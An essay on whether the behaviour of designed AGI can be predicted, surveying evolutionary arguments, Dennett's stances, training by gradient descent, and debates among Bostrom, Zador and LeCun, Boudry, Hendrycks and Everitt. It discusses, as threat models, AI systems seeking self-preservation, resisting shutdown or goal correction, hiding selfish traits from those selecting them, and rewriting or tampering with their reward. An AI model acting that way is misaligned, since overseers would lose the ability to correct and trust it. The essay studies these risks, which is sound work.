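# Can the behaviour of designed artificial general intelligence be predicted?

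## How evolution helps us predict people, and how AI is made

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do. People predict one another's behaviour partly by relying on the brain and drives they share through a common evolutionary history. An AGI would lack that history, because engineers would make it and it would have no ancestors that had to find food, escape predators and raise young. Can knowledge of how engineers made an AGI help us predict its behaviour instead? This design knowledge includes the system's specification, architecture, training data, training objective and internal workings, and any properties that someone has proved it to have.

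The developers of an artificial general intelligence must decide whether to release it before seeing what it does in most of the situations it will meet. A regulator licensing it faces the same decision, usually with less information. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, a philosophical paper on the goals of very capable AI, points out that prediction becomes more important as the agent becomes more powerful. A wrong guess about a chess program only loses a game, but a wrong guess about a system that can move money or run a laboratory may lead to harm that nobody can undo.

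### What a shared history contributes

Bostrom asks readers to picture the brains of the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the television comedian Benny Hill side by side. The two personalities seem very different, but an observer might not be able to tell which brain was whose, and a microscope would show the same layers of cortex made of the same types of neuron. Bostrom grants in a footnote that differences that look small can greatly affect function.

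The common brain comes with common drives. Bostrom lists motives we could reasonably expect in any evolved creature, even one from another planet: concern with food, air, temperature, effort, injury, disease, predators, reproduction and the protection of offspring. Members of a social species might also be loyal to their group, resent free-riders and care about their reputation. These motives let us predict many things about a complete stranger. She will pull her hand off a hot stove, want to eat before the day is out and mind if a colleague humiliates her in public, and she will probably put her own child ahead of someone else's.

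People rarely work from a list, though. A chess player who wants to know what her opponent will do can imagine sitting on the other side of the board and see which move comes to mind. Simulation theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), holds that this is how people typically read other minds. On this account, the player feeds her opponent's supposed beliefs and goals into her own decision-making and attributes the resulting decision to the opponent. *Against Simulation* (Saxe, 2005) compares using one's own mind this way to sending a miniature inner tube down a scale model of a water slide, instead of solving equations, to find out where a full-sized tube will land.

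Saxe herself argues against the theory because people mispredict each other in systematic ways that a faithful model would not produce. The main rival account is that people have tacit knowledge of what makes others act. This dispute matters less for predicting machines, because on either account people have learned and tested the method on other people, and it can fail on a system unlike them. *An anthropomorphic AI dilemma*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, illustrates the likeness that would be missing with a coffee cup, which means much the same to two people, so what one of them does with it makes sense to the other. Using the method where that likeness is absent leads to anthropomorphism, which means assuming without evidence that a non-human system has human motives or ways of thinking.

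### Why human minds share one design

Human brains are very alike, even though every person (identical twins aside) carries a unique set of genes. *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) gives the standard explanation, which concerns complex adaptations. These are working structures with many interdependent parts, such as the eye, that natural selection has fitted to some task. (Natural selection is change in a population because heritable variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce.) Building such a structure takes hundreds or thousands of genes. Each child inherits a random half of each parent's genes, so if some people had one full set and others had a different one, their children would get mixtures that built neither structure properly. The genes for a complex adaptation can therefore reliably occur together only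 if nearly everybody has them.

Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on AI risk, illustrates this with a calculation in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. If an adaptation needs six genes, and each occurs independently in 10% of the population, the chance that one person has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Selection can hardly favour the separate genes, since each is useful only with the other five. Complex adaptations therefore have to evolve one gene at a time. Gene A spreads because it helps by itself, and a gene B that depends on A gains much of an advantage only once A is common.

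The same arithmetic shows that each gene must be nearly universal. If six genes are each present in 90% of people, about 53% of people have all six. If a hundred genes are all required, and each is present in 99% of people, only 37% have the complete working set.

A reader replying to Yudkowsky's essay objected that gene B, which helps only in combination with gene A, can spread when just 20% of the population has A, as long as B does no harm without it. B's average advantage is then a fifth of what it would be if everyone had A. The objection is right, and it means B can start to spread when A is less common than the essay suggests. But it does little to support the idea that large sets of genes could persist for long in some people and not in others.

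On this account, the remaining differences between people are mostly differences of degree. Stomachs, for example, vary in size, shape and acidity but are all recognisably stomachs. Tooby and Cosmides suppose that everyone has the same complex mechanism for regulating aggression but that its threshold varies with people's genes, so that some have a "shorter fuse" than others. They also allow exceptions. Men and women differ in many coordinated ways, although everyone carries nearly all the genetic instructions for both sexes, and a switch on the Y chromosome determines which set the body follows. Selection can also maintain several variants when each does better the rarer it is. Some of the essay's readers thought that distinct personality types might persist in this way. Tooby and Cosmides accept that people may follow different social strategies, but they expect that everyone has the machinery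 for all of them and that circumstances, or at most a single gene, determine which one a person uses.

So the argument supports forecasts about strangers, including strangers from far away. Tooby and Cosmides cite genetic surveys in which 85% of human variation lies within local groups and only 7% between what the surveys called races. The argument supports much less about what a particular person will do. Tooby and Cosmides hypothesise that everyone has a jealousy mechanism that evidence of infidelity sets off, so a person who has never met such evidence may never have felt jealous. Forecasting the behaviour requires knowing the circumstances as well as the mechanism. A trait that everyone shares also can't explain why one clerk reports a fraud and another keeps quiet. There is doubt about the mechanisms too, since researchers find it hard to tell an adaptation from a by-product of one.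 The online notes *Evolutionary psychology* treat this difficulty as a reason for caution, not for giving up.

The argument depends on sexual recombination, which forces human minds into one design but does not occur in machines. An engineer who redesigns a car or a computer can change many parts at once and adjust each to the others, which random mutation practically never does. Two AI systems may therefore have as much or as little in common as their makers give them, and the range of possible minds is far wider than the human range.

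### Actions, tendencies and outcomes

"Predicting behaviour" can mean predicting single actions, outcomes or general tendencies, and evidence that is good for one may be worthless for another. *Belief in Intelligence*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, gives the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose local friend drives her to the airport. She cannot predict his single actions, such as whether he will turn left or right at the next junction. She can predict that they will arrive at the airport, and she could have done so without knowing which part of the city they would start from. If she has ridden with him before, she may also know a general tendency of his, such as braking late.

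Each forecast requires different knowledge. She can predict the tendency if she has a record of past drives and some reason to think that today's will be like them. Predicting the outcome requires knowing that her friend wants her to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the roads. Yudkowsky makes the same point with Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. A weak player trying to guess the next move would choose whichever one looks best to him, whether Kasparov or a lesser grandmaster is playing. Believing that Kasparov is stronger would change only the probability that the weak player gives to a Kasparov win.

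Predicting outcomes is an odd and powerful method, but it can fail when we are wrong about the goal. If the visitor is wrong about where her friend wants to go, his skill as a driver will take her somewhere she didn't predict. Tendencies can mislead in another way. A system that behaves well in 999 cases out of 1,000 has an excellent record, but over a million uses it would still behave badly about a thousand times. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the bad cases are. When a single one could be a disaster, a regulator needs to know about particular actions as well as their frequency. Most of what we can learn about people from evolution concerns tendencies.

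### Three stances towards one chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked what a forecaster has to assume to predict anything. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three strategies, which he called stances, that a person might adopt towards a computer that plays chess.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a chess computer will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, they could work out its next move by tracing the flow of energy through every component, but Dennett called this a "pointless and herculean labor" because there are too many variables for anyone to track. The physical stance is useful when something breaks. If the machine has no power, nothing will happen when the player types in a move, and no knowledge of chess or of the program would have helped to predict that.

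Taking the design stance means predicting what a system will do from what each part is for, while ignoring the physics. Someone who has the program can follow its instructions to work out the computer's reply to any move. The prediction depends on the machine working as designed, so a burnt-out circuit would make it wrong. The design stance can also describe the machine in less detail, as a part that proposes moves and a part that tests their consequences.

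Someone who takes the intentional stance towards a chess computer works out the best move, given the goal of checkmate, the rules, and the computer's information about the position, and predicts that the computer will play it. This assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good, so the method misses blunders caused by flaws in the program. Dennett claimed that a person who ascribes beliefs and desires to the computer gets usable predictions, and that an opponent who refuses to do so is likely to lose. He did not claim that the computer really has beliefs and desires. Even in 1971, he judged that the best chess programs had become too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, so the intentional stance was the only practical one for an opponent.

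The assumption that a system is well designed needs a justification. For a chess computer, it is the programmers' skill. For animals, Dennett appealed to natural selection. He argued that an explorer who found unfamiliar moving things on a distant planet, and had reason to think they had evolved, could assume that they respond sensibly to the common dangers and opportunities around them and do not normally desire their own destruction. The explorer could then work out what they need and start predicting their behaviour. The creatures need not resemble humans, but they must have a history of selection. An AGI made by engineers would not have that kind of history, so a forecaster would need other grounds for judging what the system does and for assuming that it does it well.

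### How people make current AI systems

Dennett's design stance suits a program that somebody wrote line by line. Engineers make today's leading AI systems differently. They write the architecture, which is the layout of a very large calculation called a neural network, but they don't set its weights by hand. The weights are the numbers that determine what the network does with any input. The engineers also choose a training objective, a formula that measures how far the network's output falls short of what they want. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the weights step by step to reduce this error.

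The smallest possible case has one weight. Let the network multiply its input by the weight, and let the weight start at 2. The training data consist of one example, with an input of 1 and a target of 1. The network's output is 2 × 1 = 2, which is too high by 1, and the squared error is 1² = 1. The next thing to find is how the error responds to a small change in the weight. For a squared error this slope, or gradient, is twice the miss times the input: 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. A positive slope means that raising the weight would raise the error, so the weight should go down. How far down depends on a setting called the learning rate, here 0.1:

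new weight = 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.8

The output is now 1.8 and the squared error has fallen to 0.64. Another step gives a weight of 1.64, and further steps bring it ever closer to 1.

Here people chose the rule "multiply the input by the weight", the training example, the way of measuring error, the learning rate and the starting value. Nobody chose the weight of 1.8, which was calculated from those choices. The same is true of every weight in a network with billions of them.

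With a single weight, anyone can see in advance where gradient descent will end, but this stops being true with two. Suppose that a network multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results, and that in every training example both inputs are 1 and the target is 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent from starting weights of 2 and 0 ends at 1.5 and −0.5, while from 0 and 2 it ends at −0.5 and 1.5. Both trained networks give the same output on the training data, but if the first input is 1 and the second is 0, a case not in the training data, one outputs 1.5 and the other −0.5. How a trained system behaves in situations that were not in its training is called generalisation, and in this example the objective and the data together do not determine it.

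Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and software agents, are trained in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, to predict each fragment from the ones before it. Training reduces the model's error, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the fragment that actually came next. The resulting network can continue almost any kind of document, but it is not yet an assistant, because a plausible continuation of a question may be another question.

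Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Developers show the model examples of the replies they want and train it to imitate them. They also use reward training, in which a scoring procedure rates the model's answers and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more probable. The scores may come from human raters, from a second model that imitates human raters, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Developers choose the examples and the scoring, but the weights still change by small numerical steps, and no one writes down the rule the finished model will use to choose between two answers. Some writers compare training to natural selection because natural selection also produced working machinery that nobody specified.

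This makes the design stance hard to apply. The engineers have the complete list of weights and know exactly how to compute with them, which is more than any neurologist has for a brain. They can also run a copy of the system on any input they like and observe the output. But they lack a description of what each part is for, which Dennett's forecaster got from the program. They know what they wanted the whole system to do, but they can use that to predict its behaviour only if the training worked as they hoped.

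### Bostrom's routes to prediction

Bostrom thought that even a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, need not be beyond prediction. His proposals turn on the difference between a final goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, which it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. He named three directions from which to approach the problem:

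- **Design competence.** If the designers are able to give the agent a particular final goal and make it stable, one can predict that the agent will pursue that goal.
- **Inheritance from a human template.** If engineers create a digital mind directly from a human one, as in a detailed emulation of a person's brain, it may keep that person's motives, unless the copying or later enhancement corrupts them.
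- **Convergent instrumental reasons.** Even someone who knows almost nothing about an agent's final goals may be able to infer some of its instrumental goals, because certain things are useful for reaching almost any goal, and a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise them.

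## The view that designers, not evolution, set an AI's drives

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, gives a reason to think that Bostrom's design-competence route could work. It responds to the fear that a sufficiently intelligent machine would do anything to survive and would end up ruling over people. Zador and LeCun argue that people got such drives from natural selection, which machines have not been through.

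### Zador and LeCun's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Drives to survive and to dominate come from natural selection, which wired them into animals as instincts.
2. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they never needed to evolve a survival instinct.
3. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means and leaves the goal open.
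4. An AI's intelligence can therefore serve whatever goals its designers set.

Zador and LeCun think people confuse intelligence with ambition because the two went together in our ancestors, who were often violent primates and used their intelligence to gain rank and mates. The two don't always go together in other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is associated more with testosterone than with intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker likewise writes that no law turns intelligent agents into conquistadors, and jokingly cites women as an advanced intelligence that evolved without this defect.

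These examples are about dominance and tell us very little about survival. A female elephant with no interest in rank will still run from a fire. The philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes Pinker's joke with approval in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* (Human Progress, 2026), and adds in a footnote that women also have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let other people rewrite their aims. A forecaster can't learn from animals whether an AI would resist a shutdown, because natural selection shaped every animal.

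Even if intelligence can serve any goal, a particular AI may not serve the one its designers intended. The article's conclusion that robots will remain under our command therefore requires designers to be able to put the intended goal into the machine, which critics deny for systems trained by gradient descent. The argument also assumes that natural selection is the only source of survival drives, but proponents of instrumental convergence hold that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running.

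### Boudry on two kinds of goal

*The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) argues that before fearing a superintelligent computer, we should ask whether it evolved by natural selection. Thousands of years of breeding have not removed the instinct for self-preservation from cattle, which still kick and bleat in distress. Boudry suggests that AI developers might aim for something like the cow in Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which comes to the table and recommends cuts of its own body to the diners. He thinks even that comparison may go too far, because breeders presumably had to remove the cow's survival instinct, while an AI need never have had one.

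In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures from the programmed goals of digital systems. Drives persist from one situation to the next and belong to a coherent self, while programmed goals are narrow and apply only in a certain context. The HAL essay gives the example of a chess program. No chess program resists being switched off one move before checkmate, even though its opponent may do well to treat it as wanting to win, as Dennett recommended. Boudry thinks engineers should build all AI like this, with goals that apply only while the system is running and that always give way to new instructions. They might add a clause that cuts the reward to zero for any resistance to shutdown.

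The chess program does show that a system can pursue a goal skilfully without a drive to stay switched on. But it has no representation of itself as a program or of an off switch, so it could not protect itself whatever its goal was. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, the academic paper behind the 2025 essay, makes much the same observation about chess programs. It also reports that developers are widely expected to have strong incentives to build systems that do understand their own situation, because such systems would be more powerful. A reader replying to *What Does AI Want?* added that AI agents already pursue goals over increasingly long periods.

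Much of Boudry's case is also advice to engineers, which helps a forecaster only if developers follow it and know how to carry it out. Carrying it out may take some care, as the zero-reward clause shows. If an AI earns nothing for a task that a shutdown interrupts, it gets zero whether it complies or resists, so the clause gives it no reason to comply.

### Objectives that engineers write down

LeCun has proposed AI whose basic drives engineers would specify directly. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) describes it as a system of connected modules. A world model predicts the results of each possible action, a cost module scores them, and the system takes the action with the lowest expected cost. Part of the cost module, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired, so training cannot alter it. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. A separate module,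 the configurator, adjusts all the others when the system switches to a new task. LeCun calls this approach objective-driven AI, and he would add guardrails, which are built-in objectives that rule out harmful plans whatever the task.

Suppose a robot of this kind has to carry a cup of hot coffee across a room. Its task cost is one point per second, and its guardrail adds 1,000 points to any plan that brings the cup within half a metre of a person. The straight route takes 20 seconds but passes that close to somebody, so its total cost is 1,020. A detour takes 35 seconds and has a cost of 35. The robot will take the detour, and anyone who has the cost function and the world model's predictions can work this out before the robot moves. The engineers know the cost function in advance and the system can calculate the cost of an action without performing it, whereas reward training usually involves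 trying actions and seeing what reward they bring.

This would make Dennett's design stance usable again, since each module has a stated purpose. But the forecast still depends on the parts the system learns. If the world model fails to predict that the person will step backwards into the detour, or the robot mistakes a child under a blanket for a cushion, the guardrail adds nothing to the cost, and the robot may do what its designers meant to forbid. Also, today's leading systems are language models, which have no separate hard-wired cost for a forecaster to examine.

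Designers could also give an AI a survival drive. The 2023 description lists pain, pleasure and hunger as examples of needs the intrinsic cost would model. In a robot, the equivalents might be damage and a low battery, and a robot with a large cost for either would act to protect itself even though it had never evolved. Boudry recommends against building in such a drive, and rejects the rule in Isaac Asimov's fiction that a robot must protect its own existence. So even if designers set an AI's drives, a forecaster has to check which ones they chose.

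Even then, we can predict an AI's behaviour from its designers' competence only if they succeed in installing the goal they chose and that goal stays the same. When all these conditions hold, we can forecast the AI's behaviour before it exists if we know who will build it and what they want. Whether designers can install the intended goal depends on training. Keeping the goal stable is a separate difficulty, because firms might go on copying whichever systems compete best until most AI systems have goals that nobody chose, or a single AI might change its own goal.

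### Competition between AI systems

Zador and LeCun's claim that AI has not been through natural selection concerns the past. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development will come under natural selection and that this allows forecasts even if we don't know how engineers will build future systems, just as people predicted eclipses before they fully understood gravity. Natural selection does not require genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, and Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects AI systems to meet them all:

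- Variation: individuals differ from one another. Companies, armies and private users will want AI agents with different skills and goals.
- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers modify existing systems, and even when they train a new one from scratch they reuse architectures and data.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others. Customers adopt the systems that work best, and competitors imitate them.

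To illustrate what might spread, Hendrycks compares two instructions a company could give its agents, "don't break the law" and "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent given the second instruction has more options, so it will sometimes earn more for its owner, and other companies will copy it.

Even a small advantage adds up. Suppose 1% of the agents in use have the lax instruction, and each time companies replace their agents, every lax agent leaves 10% more copies than a strict one. The ratio of lax to strict agents starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 per round, so lax agents outnumber strict ones after 49 rounds. If companies replace their agents every month, this takes about four years. Hendrycks points out that the number of generations matters, not the number of years, and that AI generations could be very short.

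Hendrycks calls the traits that would win "selfish", meaning that they help an agent's own information spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Male lions that kill their rivals' cubs are selfish in this sense. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones, because less altruistic systems will outcompete them.

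Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows, because the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Lax agents won in the calculation above only because companies made more copies of them. If customers and regulators catch enough lax agents that each leaves 10% fewer copies than a strict one, the ratio of lax to strict agents halves about every seven rounds. Both cases meet Lewontin's conditions, since both have variation, retention and differential fitness.

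Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit their traits from a few parents with rare copying errors, change comes in small steps, and nobody directs the process. In AI development, by contrast, companies borrow ideas from one another, so lines of descent mix, and engineers can redesign a large part of a system at once. Most importantly for Boudry and Friederich, people with some foresight decide which systems to continue and which to drop.

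Boudry and Friederich compare AI design to domestication, which biologists usually define by whether humans control reproduction. Breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, which has made many breeds meek, even though dogs meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection just as wolves do. Similarly, OpenAI decided to build GPT-5 as a successor to GPT-4; GPT-4 did not compete in the wild and produce it by itself. Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction.

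The comparison with domestication therefore supports a forecast that AI systems will have the traits people select for, and people can select only for traits they can observe. Hendrycks notes that a product may spread because it merely appears useful. Boudry accepts in *What Does AI Want?* that people will probably have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, as dog breeders did for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Selecting this way has gone wrong before, for example when plant breeders produced poisonous potatoes.

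An AI that understood the selection process might also hide the traits that would count against it. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with a motive to hide its selfishness must already be selfish, so this can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, whose argument is about the origin of selfishness. A regulator would still worry about hidden selfishness from another source, which Boudry and Friederich say their argument does not rule out.

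Boudry and Friederich also doubt that market competition must make AI more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power became safer too. But they acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aviation or nuclear power. Engineers understand reactors well enough to list the main ways they can fail. A general AI has far more uses, and its developers understand its workings far less well.

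Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money, blind selection could take over and produce the drives that Hendrycks fears. They liken this to domestic animals going feral. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to a statement on their work from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI could also pass on acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. Müller and his colleagues see this as a reason for alarm about how fast AI could evolve, while Boudry and Friederich think design makes evolution less Darwinian.

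The remaining dispute is mostly about how close the danger is. Boudry thinks Müller and his co-authors overstate it, though he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Zador and LeCun's claim about natural selection holds for now, in that people still decide which systems to build and release, but it will remain true only as long as people control how those systems are copied.

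### An AI that can rewrite its own goal

Even if designers controlled copying, a single AI could still change its own goal. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, agrees with Zador and LeCun that we should expect a desire to keep existing only in systems that evolved. An evolved system has no stated goal, but variants that fail to persist disappear, so its behaviour ends up serving persistence. A designed system has an explicit utility function, a rule from its maker that scores outcomes. Menezes predicts that a designed superintelligence would eventually discover how to change this rule and then stop doing anything.

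The example is a sliding-block puzzle, a three-by-three grid with eight numbered tiles and one gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. After *n* steps, the score is

100 − *n* if the tiles are in order, and −*n* if they are not.

The starting position is two moves from the solution, so the best possible score is 100 − 2 = 98. A program that makes a wrong move and takes it back needs four moves and gets 96. Subtracting a point for each move therefore makes the program look for the shortest solution.

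If the program could also replace its scoring rule with one that returns infinity for every position, it would do so, because no arrangement of the tiles can score higher than infinity. It would then leave the tiles where they are and have nothing further to do. Menezes argues that the same holds for any intelligent system with a utility function, and that locking the function away would not help, because a superintelligence could by definition find a way round the lock that no human designer had thought of. A good lock might even increase the danger, because the longer it held, the more likely the AI would be to start an evolutionary process before rewriting its utility function, and whatever evolved would have a drive to persist.

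The weak point is the comparison between 98 and infinity, because the two scores come from different rules. If the rewrite counts as one step, the two plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Score under the present rule | Score under the rule in force afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Put the tiles in order in two moves | 98 | 98 |
| Rewrite the rule and stop | −1 | infinity |

Judged by the agent's present rule, rewriting that rule is a bad plan because it leaves the tiles out of order. Menezes's result holds only if the agent judges each plan by the rule it will have afterwards. A superintelligence may well be able to bypass any safeguard on its utility function, but it has no reason to try if it judges by its present rule.

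Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved general results of this kind in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Their agents receive a utility between 0 and 1 at every step and multiply it by a discount factor, γ, for each step of delay. The highest possible total is therefore 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. An agent that judges the future by its future utility function can guarantee itself this maximum by switching to a function that always returns 1, so making the switch is an optimal policy for it. The paper's example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it make this change. Everitt and colleagues associate the incentive with agents that optimise their utility at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes reward training.

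The outcome changes if the chess agent judges by its present function and foresees how a rewrite would affect its later moves. A future version of itself that was equally satisfied with every position would win fewer games, so the agent does not rewrite its function that way. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent makes only modifications that keep its later choices optimal by the original function. An agent that judges by its present function but ignores how a rewrite would affect its later choices is indifferent to rewriting, and it may damage itself by accident.

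An agent that rewrites its utility function may still remain active. After the chess agent sets its utility to 1 for ever, it could still lose utility if somebody changed the function back. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might become a "survival agent", which cares only about staying in operation to keep collecting its worthless score. It might instead be indifferent to being shut down, and they leave open which conditions lead to which outcome. The possibility of a survival agent counts against the first step of Zador and LeCun's argument, because the agent's drive to survive would come from a designer's choice of scoring method, without natural selection.

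These theorems are about ideal agents that always choose the best policy and know what every rewrite would do, and no existing AI is like that. They also don't cover an agent that keeps its utility function but tampers with the information that goes into it. For example, the chess agent could alter the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

Within those limits, Everitt and colleagues support part of the design-competence route, since designers who chose the right way of judging plans could expect the agent to keep the goal they set. But the agent would keep a mistaken goal just as firmly, and Everitt and colleagues expect it to resist designers who try to correct the error. People would then stay in command only if they had specified the goal correctly at the start or had found a goal that includes accepting correction. Boudry's conditional goals are meant to include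 this, but the theorems do not show how to build them.

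## The view that goals predict behaviour whatever a mind's origin

Bostrom and Yudkowsky think we can predict something useful about an AI without knowing which goal its designers managed to install. Predictions based on the designers' intentions require that knowledge. They argue that comparing an AI with a person is a poor way to predict it. They also argue that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to seek certain things, such as staying in operation, so we can expect such an agent to seek them whatever its origin.

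### A small cluster among possible minds

Bostrom asks readers to imagine a space that contains every possible mind, with similar minds close together. Human minds form a small, tight cluster, in which even Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill are close neighbours. Bostrom expects an evolved alien to have some familiar motives, such as concern with food and injury, but an AI need not share even these. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi for ever. Bostrom thinks goals like these would be easier to build into an AI than human values.

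Yudkowsky supports the same conclusion by counting possible minds. If a trillion bits are enough to describe a mind, there are two to the power of a trillion possible descriptions, so a claim about what all minds do has that many chances to be false. He thinks people make such claims because they imagine themselves in the machine's place. His example, which Bostrom quotes, is the old science-fiction magazine cover of a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist finds the woman attractive and forgets that her attractiveness depends on who is looking. An alien that evolved differently would have no reason to find her attractive.

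### Kasparov and Deep Blue

People also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a machine must behave like a "mere machine", rigidly and without insight. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, identifies both mistakes in Garry Kasparov's predictions about chess computers.

In 1989 Kasparov told an interviewer that no machine would ever beat him, and that real intelligence included intuition and imagination. In February 1996 he played the first game of a match against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Deep Blue gave up a pawn with no forced way to win it back. Kasparov had believed that computers could not judge the long-term value of breaking up an opponent's pawns. He called the sacrifice a "wonderful and extremely human move".

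Deep Blue found the move by searching through an enormous number of continuations and scoring the resulting positions with a fairly simple formula. Because it looked so far ahead, the long-term effects of a weak pawn structure influenced its choice even though it had no intuition about pawns. Kasparov had treated it as a mere machine, but *If Anyone Builds It* traces this to an assumption about people, that if human players need intuition to find such moves, a player without intuition must miss them. The same reasoning would suggest that a player with no desire to win must play badly. A human champion who lost that desire probably would, but Deep Blue played well without ever having it.

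Kasparov still won the 1996 match. By his own account, he worked out the program's priorities, such as winning material and attacking the king, and avoided giving it anything concrete to calculate towards. So he did better when he reasoned from the program's goals than from what machines are like. He lost the rematch in 1997, however.

### How much of the space will engineers explore?

The philosopher Colin Allen questions how much the size of the space of possible designs matters, in a reply printed with Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012) in the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. Allen agrees with Yudkowsky that engineering, like evolution, explores only a tiny fraction of that space, but he adds that history constrains both processes. Engineers start from existing platforms, adapt old designs to new uses, and test and refine the results. Allen therefore wants forecasts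 to start from actual engineering. The risks might be quite different if superhuman AI developed out of self-driving cars rather than military robots.

Allen's point is a good reply to the counting argument. Engineers build on existing designs, so we can infer very little from the number of possible minds about which one they will build next. But those designs are mostly of other machines, as when Deep Blue drew on earlier chess programs, so the point doesn't justify comparing AI with people. It favours making predictions from knowledge of a system's design over making them from human analogy or claims about minds in general. Language models complicate this because they learn from human writing.

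### Almost any goal, and some of the same means

Bostrom's positive argument has two parts. The first is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. There are minor exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it does not imply that engineers would find every combination equally easy to build.

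One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is morally right and then want to do it. Bostrom replies that an agent could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever else it takes to be motivated by moral facts. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. We may call him irrational, but he could still be excellent at getting what he prefers.

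Zador and LeCun also separate intelligence from goals, and they find this reassuring because it leaves designers free to choose a system's goals. Bostrom concludes from the same separation that nobody can count on a very intelligent system to be kind or wise. By itself, the separation also makes prediction harder, since knowing that a system is intelligent doesn't help us infer what it wants.

The instrumental convergence thesis is meant to make up for this. It holds that some things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

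The argument for self-preservation applies to an agent whose goal extends some way into the future. If the agent is still running then, it can usually help achieve the goal, so it has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own existence. The argument for preserving goals is that an agent's future self would do less to achieve its present goal if it had a different one, which is why Everitt and colleagues' chess agent didn't rewrite its utility function. The same argument gives an agent a reason to stop other people from changing its goal. Bostrom thinks that preserving goals is in a sense more basic than survival for software, which can make exact copies of itself. A program might have no reason to avoid deletion if a copy with the same goal kept running.

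The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had put forward the same underlying idea in 2008. He argued that advanced AI systems would probably all have certain "basic drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would call those reasons a drive. The distinction matters for Zador and LeCun's argument because an agent with a reason to avoid shutdown would not need an instinct that only natural selection could supply.

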